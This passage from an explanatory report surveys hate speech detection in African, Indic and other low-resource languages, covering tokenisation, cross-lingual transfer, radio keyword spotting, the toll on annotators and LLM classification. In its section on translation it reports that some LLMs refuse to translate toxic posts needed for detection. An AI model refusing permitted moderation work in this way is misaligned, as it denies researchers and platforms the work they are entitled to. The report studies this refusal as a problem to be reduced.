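| GPT-4o, 20 examples | 71.7 |

(The paper's text gives GPT-4o 61.9 and 70.8 instead of 62.7 and 71.7, so differences of a point between methods mean little.)

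On average, models fine-tuned on a few thousand labelled tweets beat GPT-4o, the strongest LLM tested, though GPT-4o dates from 2024. The gap was largest for Hausa, where GPT-4o scored 58 with twenty examples and the fine-tuned model scored 82. Most of GPT-4o's improvement came from the first five examples. Fine-tuning on all 15 languages together beat fine-tuning on a single language for 12 of the 15, usually by a small margin.

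The averages conceal big differences in how well the models recognised hate. These are the F1 scores for the hateful class alone:

| Language | Hateful tweets collected | Fine-tuned on that language | Fine-tuned on all 15 | GPT-4o, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yorùbá | 150 | 7 | 12 | 53 |
| Zulu | 147 | 69 | 80 | 68 |
| Igbo | 251 | 91 | 91 | 75 |
| Hausa | 343 | 80 | 73 | 41 |
| Somali | 388 | 31 | 33 | 45 |

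GPT-4o did far better than the fine-tuned model at detecting hate speech in Yorùbá. Muhammad and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of hateful Yorùbá tweets. They say they reserved at least 100 tweets of each class for testing, which would have left at most 50 hateful ones for training. But the fine-tuned model did well on Zulu, which had even fewer hateful tweets. One possible reason is that a model may need only a few examples to learn one kind of attack. Nearly all the target labels in the Zulu and Igbo sets are for ethnicity, whereas the Yorùbá labels are spread over ethnicity, politics, religion, gender and other targets.

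Chance probably mattered too. The class-by-class scores come from a single training run, in which the model trained on all 15 languages had a macro F1 of 59 on Yorùbá, but its average over five runs was 74. If both figures measure the same thing, the other runs must have detected much more hate, because an average of 74 with the other two classes in the low 80s implies an average F1 of about 56 on hateful tweets. Another fine-tuned model, AfriTeVa V2, averaged 80 on Yorùbá, slightly above GPT-4o's 77. With so few hateful examples, fine-tuning seems more unreliable than hopeless, so anyone building a detector this way should train it several times and check its score on the hateful class each time.

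GPT-4o's advantage looks more reliable in Algerian Arabic, where it averaged 79 with twenty examples, compared with 63 for the best fine-tuned model. The Algerian training set may have had only 716 tweets, but the sizes of the Algerian and Moroccan sets are swapped between two of the paper's tables.

### Splitting words

A tokeniser cuts text into pieces from a fixed list so that a model can process it. For multilingual models such as mBERT, engineers build the list by starting with single characters and repeatedly joining neighbours that often occur together. Languages with more text get more pieces of their own. To split a word, mBERT's tokeniser takes the longest listed piece that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches the start of what is left, until the whole word is split.

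*KinyaColBERT* (2025) gives the output for a question in Kinyarwanda about which tools can help to cover chicks. The verb is *bishobora*, "can":

| Method | Pieces |
|---|---|
| By grammar | bi + shobor + a |
| By mBERT | bis + ho + bora |

In *bishobora*, the prefix *bi-* agrees with the word for "tools", the root *shobor* means "be able", and *-a* is a verb ending. The tokeniser first matches *bis*, which is on its list, and then splits the remaining *hobora* into *ho* and *bora*, so no piece contains the root. If the subject is people, the verb becomes *bashobora*, and unless the tokeniser happens to cut both words in the same place, the pieces give the model little evidence that they are the same verb. The model can still learn what *bis*, *ho* and *bora* mean together, but only from many examples, and there isn't much Kinyarwanda text. mBERT splits the eight words of the whole question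 into 23 pieces.

Kinyarwanda has 16 noun classes, according to *KinyaEmbed* (2026), and other words change form to agree with the class of the noun. A model can handle these forms by splitting words into their grammatical parts. KinyaBERT, a model for Kinyarwanda alone, does this with a program that analyses each word's structure, and it outperforms models that split words into frequently occurring pieces, according to *KINLP at SemEval-2023 Task 12* (2023). Each language needs its own program of this kind, which takes linguists and time to write.

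Code-mixing makes splitting even harder. Protesters in Kenya used the hashtag *#TupataneTuesday*, which means "let's meet each other on Tuesday". A program needs to recognise *Tupatane* as Swahili before it can divide the word into *tu-* ("we"), *-pat-* ("meet") and *-ane* ("each other"), but language identification often fails on mixtures like this.

Shahid and colleagues also heard about errors in stemming, which reduces words to their roots so that a detector can treat *beautiful* and *beautify* alike. Tamil tools often reduce *mulaicchu* ("nipples"), a word common in sexual harassment, to *mulai* ("sprout"), so the detector misses it. Software that standardises informal spelling can also confuse two uses of *aammaa*, which Tamil speakers may write as an enthusiastic "yes" or as a distorted form of "mother" in a gendered slur. Fine-tuned models usually work without stemming, so stemming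 errors matter most for older detectors and keyword searches.

### Is it mainly a lack of data?

Shahid and colleagues think "data scarcity" is too shallow an explanation. In their account, colonial governments suppressed local languages, leaving less writing to digitise. Technology companies now collect posts from users in former colonies, keep them for their own models and offer little in return. When Quechua linguists approached Google about building text collections, the company proposed that they volunteer. The tools treat English as the default. More data gathered in the same way, from old Bibles and machine translation, would have the same faults.

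In Senegal, for example, more than 80% of the population speaks Wolof, and a 1971 decree recognised it as a national language. Yet French remained the language of schooling. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (Mbaye, Mbengue and colleagues, 2026) recounts how several attempts to change that failed for lack of money, planning and political will. Few people therefore follow Wolof's official spelling, so the Wolof that does appear on social media is inconsistent and hard for software to analyse. A survey of more than 1,900 papers on African language technology found only 32 about Wolof. Some of this may change, since a bilingual teaching programme now covers about two-thirds of Senegal's elementary schools.

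Arnett and Bergen (2024), however, argue in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* that the amount of data explains most of the difference in performance between agglutinative and fusional languages. Agglutinative languages such as Turkish build words from separate parts strung together, while fusional languages such as English pack several meanings into one ending. Across 1,989 small models covering 252 languages, models did worse on agglutinative languages even when they trained on equal numbers of word pieces.

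Arnett and Bergen then tested three explanations for the gap. They checked in 22 languages whether tokenisers split words at grammatical boundaries (*book* + *s* rather than *boo* + *ks*) and found no evidence that this accounted for the gap. They found some evidence that tokenisers are less efficient in agglutinative languages. The gap shrank most when they equalised the amount of training text and allowed for the extra bytes some languages need to express the same content. They concluded that no language is harder for a model to learn because of its grammar.

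This conflicts directly with what the Quechua and Tamil specialists told Shahid and colleagues, who cite the same paper as evidence that models favour languages resembling English. Both groups may be partly right. Arnett and Bergen tested tokenisers that each served one language, while the specialists mostly complained about multilingual models, which split Quechua or Kinyarwanda text into pieces chosen largely for other languages. The models in the study were also small and were tested mainly on how well they predicted text, not on whether they recognised abuse. Other research is divided, sometimes over the same language. Arnett and Bergen list one study in which grammatical splitting helped with Korean and another in which it didn't.

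The *AfriHate* scores give little support to the idea that complex grammar is the main obstacle. Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu all build long words from many parts, yet the best multilingual detector scored 91 on Swahili and 87 on both Xhosa and Zulu. It scored only 69 on Nigerian Pidgin, whose words change very little. Pidgin has the second-largest set of tweets, so a lack of data doesn't easily explain the low score either. The scores aren't strictly comparable, though, because the team collected tweets differently in each language. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that Gemini 2.0, a Google LLM, sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, and linked the gaps among African languages to how much data each has. However, recognising a topic is much easier than recognising a coded insult.

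The two sides often answer different questions. Arnett and Bergen explain why a model does badly on a language, and Shahid and colleagues explain why the data it needs are missing. The structural explanation is convincing for Wolof and Quechua. Its colonial part fits Amharic less well, because Ethiopia was under European occupation only briefly and Amharic has long been a language of government. Poverty and a small advertising market seem enough to explain Amharic's shortage of labelled data. Shahid and colleagues also base their case on interviews with 22 people, half of them at Western institutions. Interviews can reveal faults but can't measure how many errors each fault causes.

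The disagreement matters most for what to do next. If data are the main problem, money can solve much of it. *AfriHate* is an encouraging example, labelled by native speakers with support from the Lacuna Fund, whose founders include Google's charitable arm and the Rockefeller Foundation. Shahid and colleagues would reply that a single grant doesn't keep a dataset up to date when slurs change at every election and platforms no longer share posts. They want governments to make platforms give researchers access to data, and funders to support lasting research groups in the countries concerned. Those measures would also produce more data, so people on either side could support them.

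### Hate speech on the radio

In many poorer countries radio is the main source of news, and a text detector can't process it. *Towards hate speech detection in low-resource languages* (Jacobs, Rakotonirina and colleagues, 2023) tests two methods of finding inflammatory words in Wolof and Swahili recordings with as little labelled speech as possible.

One method transcribes the audio and searches the transcript. The team took a speech model already trained on half a million hours of unlabelled recordings in 128 languages, including Swahili but not Wolof, and fine-tuned it on 30 hours, one hour or five minutes of transcribed speech. The other method skips transcription. Someone supplies about ten spoken examples of each keyword, and software converts them into a single list of numbers. It then cuts the recordings into short overlapping stretches, converts each in the same way, and flags those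 closest to the keyword. The conversion model was trained on Abkhazian, Czech, Basque, Swedish and Tamil, so the method needed only about a minute of Swahili or Wolof examples.

Five minutes of transcribed speech gave high precision (95% in Swahili and 88% in Wolof) but found fewer than half the occurrences of the keywords, which were ordinary words in clean recordings of people reading aloud. With 30 hours, F1 rose from about 60 to 98 in Swahili and 90 in Wolof. Matching sounds gave an F1 of 57 in Swahili and 50 in Wolof, though it found more of the occurrences than the five-minute system.

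The team then ran both methods on broadcasts from three Kenyan radio stations, searching for 14 words that local experts considered inflammatory, among them *mende* ("cockroaches"), *panga* ("machete") and *kabila* ("tribe"). A Swahili speaker listened to 100 clips that each system had flagged:

| System | Clips that contained a keyword | Clips that contained music |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription, 30 hours of training | 52% | 30% |
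| Transcription, 1 hour | 42% | 29% |
| Transcription, 5 minutes | 36% | 17% |
| Matching sounds, about 1 minute of examples | 45% | 2% |

On messy audio, then, a minute of examples did about as well as 30 hours of transcripts, which would help a monitoring group that had to start work in a new language within days. But the comparison is rough. With 100 clips per system, each percentage could be off by about ten points. The listener also heard the sound-matching system's 100 best matches but a random selection from the transcription systems, which favours sound matching. Since nobody transcribed the broadcasts, we don't know how many keywords either method missed.

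Detecting a keyword also doesn't establish that a clip contains hate speech. A presenter who says *vita* ("war") may be reading the news, and a mention of machetes will trigger the same alert whether the presenter is begging listeners to put them down or telling them to pick them up. Jacobs and colleagues intended people to listen to every flagged clip, but at 45% precision, more than half of those clips would not contain the keyword.

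*Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages* (2026) reports that some later systems, which classify the audio directly instead of looking for particular words, can match or beat those that rely on transcription. Labelled recordings are still scarce. ADIMA, one of the most important collections, has 11,775 clips in ten Indian languages, but its labels cover only profanity, according to *ToxicTone* (2025). Such labels do not identify hate speech that contains no profanity, such as a politely worded call for an expulsion.

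### The effect on annotators

Labelling abuse means reading or hearing it, and in a small language the same few people do most of the labelling. Three annotators labelled all 3,901 Twi tweets in *AfriHate*, and 95% of those tweets were abusive or hateful. Muhammad and colleagues paid their annotators more than the minimum wage and let them stop at any time. Several researchers told Shahid and colleagues that they use undergraduates as annotators because their budgets are small, and that they can't offer the students any mental health support.

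Evidence on how much this work harms annotators is limited. Al Emadi and Zaghouani (2024), in *Emotional Toll and Coping Strategies*, conclude that long exposure damages annotators' mental and physical health and can cause symptoms of post-traumatic stress. But they relied on existing literature, much of it about content moderators, who also watch violent videos. They didn't interview annotators because they had no ethics board approval to do so.

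Two figures on raters' well-being come from English-language AI research. In an earlier study cited by *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), 62.3% of raters said labelling toxic text affected their well-being more negatively than labelling other text. The 2022 project mixed harmful and harmless material and let people skip tasks, and raters reported a worse effect than from similar work in only 12 of 533 completed surveys (2.3%). The tasks were different, and the researchers didn't test whether mixing and skipping explained the lower figure, but both precautions are easy to adopt.

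*NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024) recommends at most three hours of annotation a day, regular breaks and meetings where people can raise problems. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) adds that a team should share out the hardest material so that it doesn't fall on a few people. This is difficult for a Twi team of three, which can take breaks but has nobody outside the team to share the work with.

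Choosing annotators for their experience of abuse adds to the emotional strain of labelling. The harassment survivors who helped the Tamil team recognised threats that others would have missed, but they had to read messages like the ones they had received. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) asked people to recall their own experiences before labelling posts, and several disclosed discrimination or religious hostility. It argues that researchers should count this emotional labour as a burden on the workers. A project that already depends on volunteers might have to label fewer posts to do so properly.

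## How well does a detector trained in one language work in another?

A detector trained in one language usually works less well in another than a detector trained on that language, but the size of the gap varies widely. In one experiment, an English-trained detector did as well as a Spanish-trained one on Spanish posts about immigrants, but scored almost 30 points lower on Spanish posts about women. Understanding what causes this variation is important because English has hundreds of thousands of labelled posts, while Quechua has almost none.

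### Why transfer works at all

A multilingual model gives each post a list of numbers, called a vector, which we can picture as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Fine-tuning on English posts moves the points for hateful posts away from those for harmless ones and sets a boundary between the two groups. A post's score depends on which side of the boundary its point is on and how far it is from the boundary.

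Suppose there were only two numbers, *c* for how contemptuous a post is and *g* for how far it concerns an ethnic group. (Real dimensions have no such tidy meanings.) After training on English, an imaginary detector might compute:

z = 4c + 3g − 4

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The boundary is the line where z is 0 and the score is 0.5.

| Post | c | g | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: "those people are all cheats" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
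| The same sentence in Swahili, placed near the English one | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.79 |
| The same sentence in Swahili, placed badly | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| English: "the market opens at eight" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The formula contains nothing specific to English, so the detector can flag the Swahili sentence without any labelled Swahili posts, provided the model places the sentence near its English translation. If the model places it on the wrong side of the boundary, the detector misses it.

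Translations end up close together in the model for at least two reasons. Languages share some word pieces, such as names, numbers, emoji and borrowed words like the Swahili *polisi*, which give the model common reference points. The model also uses the same internal settings to predict missing words in every language, so it is efficient to represent "thief" and *mwizi* similarly if they appear in similar contexts. The shared pieces help but don't seem to be essential. Hindi and Urdu are very similar when spoken but use different scripts, so they share few written pieces. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) trained a detector on each of 14 languages and tested it on all the others, and the best result was still from Urdu to Hindi.

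### Using an English detector as it is

Zero-shot transfer, the cheapest approach, applies the English-trained detector without any labelled posts in the new language. Before multilingual models were common, researchers did this by aligning separate vectors for English and foreign words so that translations matched. Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested transfer from English to German, according to *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (2026). *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) describes similar English-to-German work that also used bootstrapping, in which a detector labels new German posts and then trains on those labels. Bootstrapping avoids the cost of paying annotators, but the detector can learn to repeat its own labelling errors.

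Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, tested the multilingual model mBERT on English, Italian and Spanish datasets with consistent definitions and labelling rules. These are the macro F1 scores out of 100:

| Posts tested | Trained on the same language | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, about immigrants | 78 | 59 |
| Italian, about women | 81 | 45 |
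| Spanish, about immigrants | 63 | 63 |
| Spanish, about women | 84 | 55 |

The tie in Spanish is less impressive than it looks, because the Spanish-trained detector was itself poor on posts about immigrants.

Newer and larger models haven't closed the gap. Bokaei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, an open LLM, for the task. Their English-trained detector scored 78 on French, 74 on Spanish and 69 on German, while detectors trained on those languages scored 90 or more. Some other pairs did far worse. A detector trained on Bengali scored 42 on German, and one trained on Chinese scored 38 on Arabic. Half the posts in those two test sets were hateful, so random guessing would have scored about 50.

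### Translating the posts

Translation can go in either direction. A team can translate English training posts into Swahili and train a detector on them. It has to translate them only once, but the translated insults may differ from the ones Swahili speakers use. Alternatively, the team can translate each incoming Swahili post into English and run an English detector on it. This requires no new training, but the platform has to translate every post it checks.

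*Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) tested the second method, translating posts into English before classifying them. In 13 of 16 languages, translation did better than ready-made classifiers that work in the original language but had not been trained on the same kind of posts. Where a classifier trained on the same kind of posts was available, translation did better in only three of seven languages. Both comparisons use the best combination of translator and English classifier and the best direct classifier. Because there are more combinations to choose from, translation has more chances to do better by luck. But it still did better in 12 of 16 languages when one classifier was used throughout.

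Translation helped more in languages with more text on the web and better translation software, so it may widen the gap between well-resourced and low-resource languages. The web collection used to measure the amount of text has 605 million documents in Russian and 280,000 in Amharic. A poor translation can also remove the hate. Facebook translated a call to kill Muslims as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar", which contains nothing for an English detector to flag.

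Another problem is that some LLMs refuse to translate toxic posts. Further training on translation made Llama 3.1 refuse less often in every language tested. Annotators checked a sample of the refused posts and found that the retrained model had translated all of them. However, the retraining improved detection mainly in well-resourced languages and sometimes worsened it in low-resource ones.

### Labelling a few posts

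In 2022 it was still unclear how many labelled posts a new language needed. Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, fine-tuned a multilingual model on 20,000 English posts and then on between 10 and 2,000 posts in the target language. They compared it with models built for the target language alone, which had no English training, and repeated each test with ten random samples. In the table, the first number in each pair is the macro F1 without English data and the second is the score with it, using the English dataset that gave the best results on Spanish:

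| Language | 20 labelled posts | 200 labelled posts | 2,000 labelled posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 50 / 66 | 72 / 75 | 84 / 82 |
| Portuguese | 46 / 63 | 67 / 70 | 73 / 72 |
| Hindi | 47 / 52 | 55 / 56 | 60 / 60 |
| Arabic | 48 / 52 | 66 / 66 | 72 / 70 |
| Italian | 40 / 63 | 73 / 73 | 79 / 77 |

Most of the improvement came from the first 200 posts. Röttger and colleagues fitted a curve to the results for each model, with N as the number of labelled posts in the target language. For Spanish, the curves are roughly:

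Without English: F1 = 28.8 + 7.9 × ln(N)

With English: F1 = 55.4 + 3.6 × ln(N)

Because the curves are logarithmic, each doubling of N adds about 5.5 points without English data and about 2.5 with it. Going from 10 posts to 20 therefore helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, which requires a hundred times as many new labels. The two curves meet at about 500 posts, after which the English data no longer helps on this test.

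English data can replace only a few hundred labelled posts in the target language. In Portuguese, a model trained on English data and 100 Portuguese posts did as well as one trained on 300 Portuguese posts alone.

Building a new detector takes more labelled posts than the table suggests. Röttger and colleagues also needed labelled posts to tune and test each model, usually 2,500 per language. They drew their samples from datasets in which between 12% and 42% of posts were hateful, whereas twenty random posts from an ordinary feed would probably contain no hate. None of the five languages is low-resource as Quechua is. All have large amounts of digital text, so a multilingual model is likely to represent their posts fairly well before anyone labels them.

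### Choosing which foreign posts to use

Later work has concentrated on choosing which foreign-language posts to train on. Ghorbanpour and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Hate Speech Detection via Cross-Lingual Nearest Neighbor Retrieval*, began with a handful of labelled posts in the target language and a pool of about 266,000 labelled posts, mostly in other languages. They converted all the posts into vectors and searched the pool for those closest to each target post, excluding any in the target language. They then fine-tuned a model on the retrieved and target posts together. For an Italian post that calls migrants parasites, the search should return English or Turkish posts that make similar attacks.

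Trained on only 20 labelled Italian posts, the model scored 54. Adding 2,000 retrieved posts raised this to 67, compared with 65 for Röttger and colleagues' method. With 2,000 labelled Italian posts, all three approaches scored between 76 and 78. Averaged over all sample sizes, adding 2,000 retrieved posts beat Röttger and colleagues' method in five of eight languages, never by much more than a point, and lost by more than two points in Spanish. The gain in accuracy is small, but the model needs a tenth as much foreign training data and nobody has to guess which English dataset will suit the language. Many hate speech datasets have licences that forbid commercial use, which limits what a company could put in its retrieval pool.

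When Ghorbanpour and colleagues retrieved only English posts, the results were about the same as with the full multilingual pool, and slightly better for Hindi. This suggests that the benefit comes mainly from choosing relevant posts rather than using many languages, although two-thirds of the full pool was already English.

Using more foreign data can make a detector worse. Ghorbanpour and colleagues examined four languages closely and found that average scores peaked at around 2,000 retrieved posts, then declined. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, found a similar effect on a much larger scale when they trained a 4-billion-parameter LLM on about 650,000 English examples from 36 datasets. The training made the model worse at classifying posts in other languages. A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset classified posts about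 as well as the original model and generally did better on functional tests, which are short posts each written to check one ability. This is probably because a little English training teaches the model what the task is, while a lot makes it rely on particular English words to classify posts.

Bokaei and colleagues compared training on one language, on all 14 together, and on small groups of languages that had transferred well to one another:

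| Tested on | One language | All 14 languages | A group that transfers well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 83 |
| Bengali | 79 | 66 | 83 |
| Malay | 78 | 62 | 80 |
| Hindi | 85 | 73 | 90 |
| Spanish | 90 | 95 | 96 |
| English | 96 | 98 | 97 |

(The single-language scores for Hindi and Bengali match those of the Urdu-trained detector, so this column seems to show the best source language, which isn't always the language tested.)

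Training on all the languages together raised scores for English and Spanish but sharply lowered them for Persian, Bengali and Malay. Unequal amounts of data explain only part of this, because Persian still scored only 67 when every language supplied the same number of posts. Training on small groups of languages worked better, raising scores by an average of about three points over training on a single language. However, Bokaei and colleagues chose the groups using the same test results, which probably inflates the gain. With two smaller models, the average gain was a little over two points.

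These results seem to conflict with *AfriHate*, where Muhammad and colleagues found that training on all 15 African languages together usually helped. *AfriHate* uses the same three labels throughout, whereas Bokaei and colleagues combined datasets from many projects, each with its own labelling rules, so their model learned from labels that sometimes contradicted one another. Nobody has tested whether this explains the different results, but if it does, consistent labels matter more than the number of languages.

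### Training on unlabelled posts

If the model places Swahili posts badly, more Swahili text should help even if nobody labels it. Belay, Azime and colleagues (2025), in *AfroXLMR-Social*, took a model for African languages and trained it further on 3.56 million unlabelled sentences from X and news sites in 14 languages. They then fine-tuned it on the *AfriHate* labels as usual. This route doesn't replace labels, but it can make each one more useful, because the model has already seen how people write online. (Much of the text available in these languages is religious.)

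The average macro F1 on *AfriHate* rose from 65.2 to 69.8. More than a third of the total gain came from Yorùbá, which rose from 53 to 78. Yorùbá scores had already varied widely between training runs in Muhammad and colleagues' experiments, so some of that gain may be due to chance. Without Yorùbá, the average gain is about three points. Xhosa gained eight points and Oromo seven, while Hausa, Somali and Swahili fell slightly.

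The amount of text doesn't explain which languages gained. Hausa got no benefit from 672,000 sentences, while Yorùbá benefited from 76,000. Hausa and Swahili may not have gained because their detectors already scored 82 and 92, which left less room for improvement, but this wouldn't explain why Somali stayed at 56. A second round of training, on unlabelled tweets from sentiment or emotion datasets, removed most of the benefit for hate speech.

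Collecting several million sentences is much cheaper than labelling them, provided they exist and platforms allow access. The Twi collection had fewer than 9,000 sentences, all from X.

### Swearing flagged as hate

A detector trained on English and Spanish flagged an Italian tweet in Nozza's test set as misogynous. The tweet used the expletive *porca puttana* to ask how on earth anyone could break a washing machine. The phrase literally means something like "pig slut", but Italians use it much as English speakers use "bloody hell".

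It made the same mistake with all 276 tweets that contained the phrase, none of which the annotators had labelled as misogynous. When tweets with a similar expletive, *porca troia*, are included, it was right about 9 out of 294, while an Italian-trained detector was right about 291. Nozza estimated how much each word or phrase contributed to a score and found that the Italian-trained detector had learned to treat the whole phrase as a sign that a tweet was harmless. The other detector responded to the words' literal meaning, as we would expect if the shared space works as intended and places *puttana* near its English translation.

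Spanish has the same problem with *puta*, which can be an insult to a woman or part of an exclamation of surprise. The detector trained on other languages correctly classified 58% of tweets containing the word, compared with 82% for the one trained on Spanish.

These expressions were unusually common in the test sets, appearing in 29% of the Italian tweets about women and 78% of the Spanish ones, because the people who built the sets had searched for such keywords. An English-trained detector would therefore make this mistake less often on an ordinary feed. When Nozza removed the expressions from the data, the English-trained detector's score on Italian rose from 45 to 66, still well below the 81 that the Italian-trained detector scored on the full data.

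### Slurs, coded words and mixed languages

Coded words cause the opposite error, where the detector misses hate speech. People in Kenya have used *madoadoa*, which means "spots", to spread hatred. The detector probably represents the word as similar to the English "spots", which appears in posts about laundry and leopards that it has learned to classify as harmless. It would have to learn from Kenyan posts that *madoadoa* can refer to people.

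Edman and colleagues' English-trained model did notably badly on slurs in other languages but was nearly perfect on harmless posts. They suggest that its original training had made it more familiar with ordinary text. The model may also have labelled posts "not hateful" whenever it didn't recognise anything in them, which would produce the same pattern. Either way, a detector trained without any examples of the local slurs can look very precise while missing most of the hate.

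Crude abuse transfers much better than abuse that relies on cultural allusions. In Bokaei and colleagues' study, a detector trained on Persian recognised a French post that told people of a "filthy race" to die. A Spanish-trained detector caught Chinese posts that used obvious insults against feminists, but missed one that discredited women by blaming an eighth-century emperor's ruin on his consort's family. A Korean-trained detector did better on posts of this kind. Bokaei and colleagues suggest shared culture only as a hypothesis to explain this, because they read selected examples and didn't measure cultural similarity.

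Code-mixing is a different difficulty. When the trader in Mombasa writes half in Swahili and half in English, with informal spellings, the model may cut the words into pieces it has rarely seen together. It then can't represent the post accurately, even if it handles each language well separately. Translation software has the same problem. Bell and colleagues list code-mixing and deliberate misspelling among the reasons toxicity is harder to transfer than other labels, but they don't measure the effect of either. Belay and colleagues' extra training might help, since posts on X often mix languages. However, they sorted sentences with language-identification tools, which may have excluded the most heavily mixed posts.

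### Different labels and different targets

A detector can also look worse than it is because hate is defined differently in the training and test datasets. Bokaei and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by keeping only the hate label in each dataset and treating everything else, including abuse, as not hateful. The labels then match, but the original annotators may still have drawn the line between hate and abuse in different places, and only some of the datasets label implicit hate.

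Detectors can perform much worse on unfamiliar datasets even within English. Edman and colleagues' model averaged 70 on English datasets when its training data included posts from each one, but 56 when they left out the tested dataset's posts and trained on all the others. Some mixture of differences in labels, topics and ways of collecting posts caused this 14-point drop. Most studies of cross-lingual transfer change the dataset whenever they change the language, so part of the language gap they report is probably a gap between datasets.

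In an extreme case from Nozza's results, a detector trained on English posts about immigrants scored only 37 on other English posts about immigrants, while one trained on Italian scored 64 on the same posts. The English-trained detector relied on hashtags such as #SendThemBack, which the dataset's creators had used to find posts. The Italian training data didn't contain those hashtags, so the Italian-trained detector couldn't have learned to rely on them.

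Transfer also depends on which group is attacked. Nozza found that transfer into Spanish worked for hate speech against immigrants but not against women. An earlier study had combined the data for the two groups, which hid this difference, and concluded that transfer was effective. Attacks on immigrants may be more alike across European countries, where they often refer to borders, crime and invasion, while much misogynistic vocabulary overlaps with everyday swearing. Attacks on an ethnic group in Kenya or a caste in India have no close equivalent in most English training data, and this kind of mismatch also affects a detector's accuracy on ordinary posts.

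Definitions of hate speech also differ in which groups they protect. Röttger and colleagues' definition follows Western law in protecting groups such as gay people, but they note that the United Arab Emirates doesn't treat sexual orientation as a protected characteristic. An English-trained detector applies its annotators' view of who is protected in every country where a platform uses it.

### Distance between languages

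Bokaei and colleagues checked what best predicted transfer across all 182 pairs of different languages. Grammatical similarity between the two languages correlated most strongly with the score (0.46, where 1 would mean that the rankings matched perfectly), followed by overlap in when the posts were collected (0.35). The difference in the amount of training data had the weakest correlation (−0.19).

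A correlation of 0.46 leaves most of the variation unexplained. An Indonesian-trained detector scored 79 on Persian, although the two languages belong to unrelated families, while a Turkish-trained detector scored only 58 on Arabic. The effect of language similarity is also hard to separate from other factors. Detectors transferred well between English, French, Spanish and German, but Bokaei and colleagues took all four datasets from the same source, covering the same years, so similar labels could have produced some of that success.

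Edman and colleagues found the worst results in Arabic and Hindi and suggest that the scripts are the cause. Script can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese did better, which they attribute to the larger amount of Chinese in the model's original training data. If so, transfer depends on how much of a language the model was originally trained on, and distance from English does the most damage when the language is also rare online. Neither study tested an African language, so we can only infer that an English-trained detector would probably do poorly on Wolof or Oromo.

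### Which failures can more data fix?

Fixing the problem with swearing takes fairly little data. When Nozza added 1% of the Italian training tweets about women (about 25 tweets) to the English and Spanish data, the score on Italian rose from 44 to 66. About 29 Spanish tweets raised the score on Spanish from 60 to 70. *Porca puttana* and *porca troia* were so frequent that 25 tweets would typically include around seven examples. A rare slur might not appear in such a small sample, so someone who knows the slur has to search for examples, and search again when people switch to a new one.

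More of the same data can make a detector worse at everything else. Röttger and colleagues also ran their models on about 3,000 functional tests per language, which cover seven target groups. These are the results for the model with English training first:

| Labelled posts in the language | Arabic, own dataset | Arabic, functional tests | Hindi, own dataset | Hindi, functional tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
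| 20 | 52 | 60 | 52 | 57 |
| 200 | 66 | 50 | 56 | 53 |
| 2,000 | 70 | 31 | 60 | 33 |

As the Arabic detector improved on its own dataset, it came to flag almost nothing in the functional tests, where a detector that never flags a post scores 23. The Arabic posts came from searches for keywords about hatred between Muslim sects, and the Hindi posts came from hashtags about Covid and Indian politics. After training on 2,000 of the Arabic posts, the detector had apparently learned to flag only sectarian hate. Tests using only posts from the same searches would have shown it improving.

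Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small batch of posts, testing the detector on different material, and then collecting the next batch from other platforms, users or keywords. This should also help the detector recognise hate speech against unfamiliar target groups, if the new posts include them.

When definitions conflict, adding more posts with conflicting labels only makes the problem worse. A platform has to choose a definition and have local annotators apply it. Hundreds of thousands of English posts labelled under another definition won't teach the model to apply the chosen definition, but a few hundred posts in the local language labelled under it may be enough if the model already handles that language well.

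Sarcasm and historical allusions are harder to detect. Bokaei and colleagues' Bengali-trained detector recognised sarcasm that the Urdu-trained one missed, so local labels help. But a detector can't learn every allusion from examples, and some posts make sense only to readers who know the recent news.

Ordinary unlabelled text may be the most useful addition for languages that the model barely represents. Belay and colleagues could collect hundreds of thousands of sentences in Amharic and Hausa because people post and publish in those languages every day. For Quechua, someone would first have to write, record or digitise much of that text.

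## Have large language models removed the need for local data?

LLMs have so far reduced the need for local data but not removed it. They can classify posts without training on any labelled examples, which would spare a team most of the work that went into *AfriHate*. In several Southeast Asian languages, the best LLM in one recent study did about as well with no labelled posts as a smaller model trained on 5,000. Results for Urdu and African languages are less consistent, and a platform still needs labels from local speakers to find out how often an LLM is wrong.

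### A written policy in place of training examples

A trained detector learns what counts as hate speech from posts that people have labelled, whereas an LLM works from written instructions. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) gave five LLMs the same short policy, followed by the post to be classified. The policy told the model to act as a content moderation assistant, defined hateful, offensive and normal posts in a phrase each, and asked for a one-word answer. An LLM treats the instructions and the post as one text and predicts the words that follow. A small program then searched the answer for one of the three labels.

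A platform would use a much longer policy, with exceptions for news reports and reclaimed slurs, and could ask the model for a reason along with the label. A reason helps a reviewer check the decision and a user appeal it. But the model generates the reason like any other text, so even a sensible reason may not reflect how the model chose the label.

The rules are also quicker to change with an LLM. When Kenyans switched from *madoadoa* to *sipangwi*, a trained detector would have needed newly labelled posts, while an LLM might have needed only a sentence in the policy explaining the new word. But someone who follows Kenyan politics still has to notice the word and write the sentence.

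### Meta's 98%

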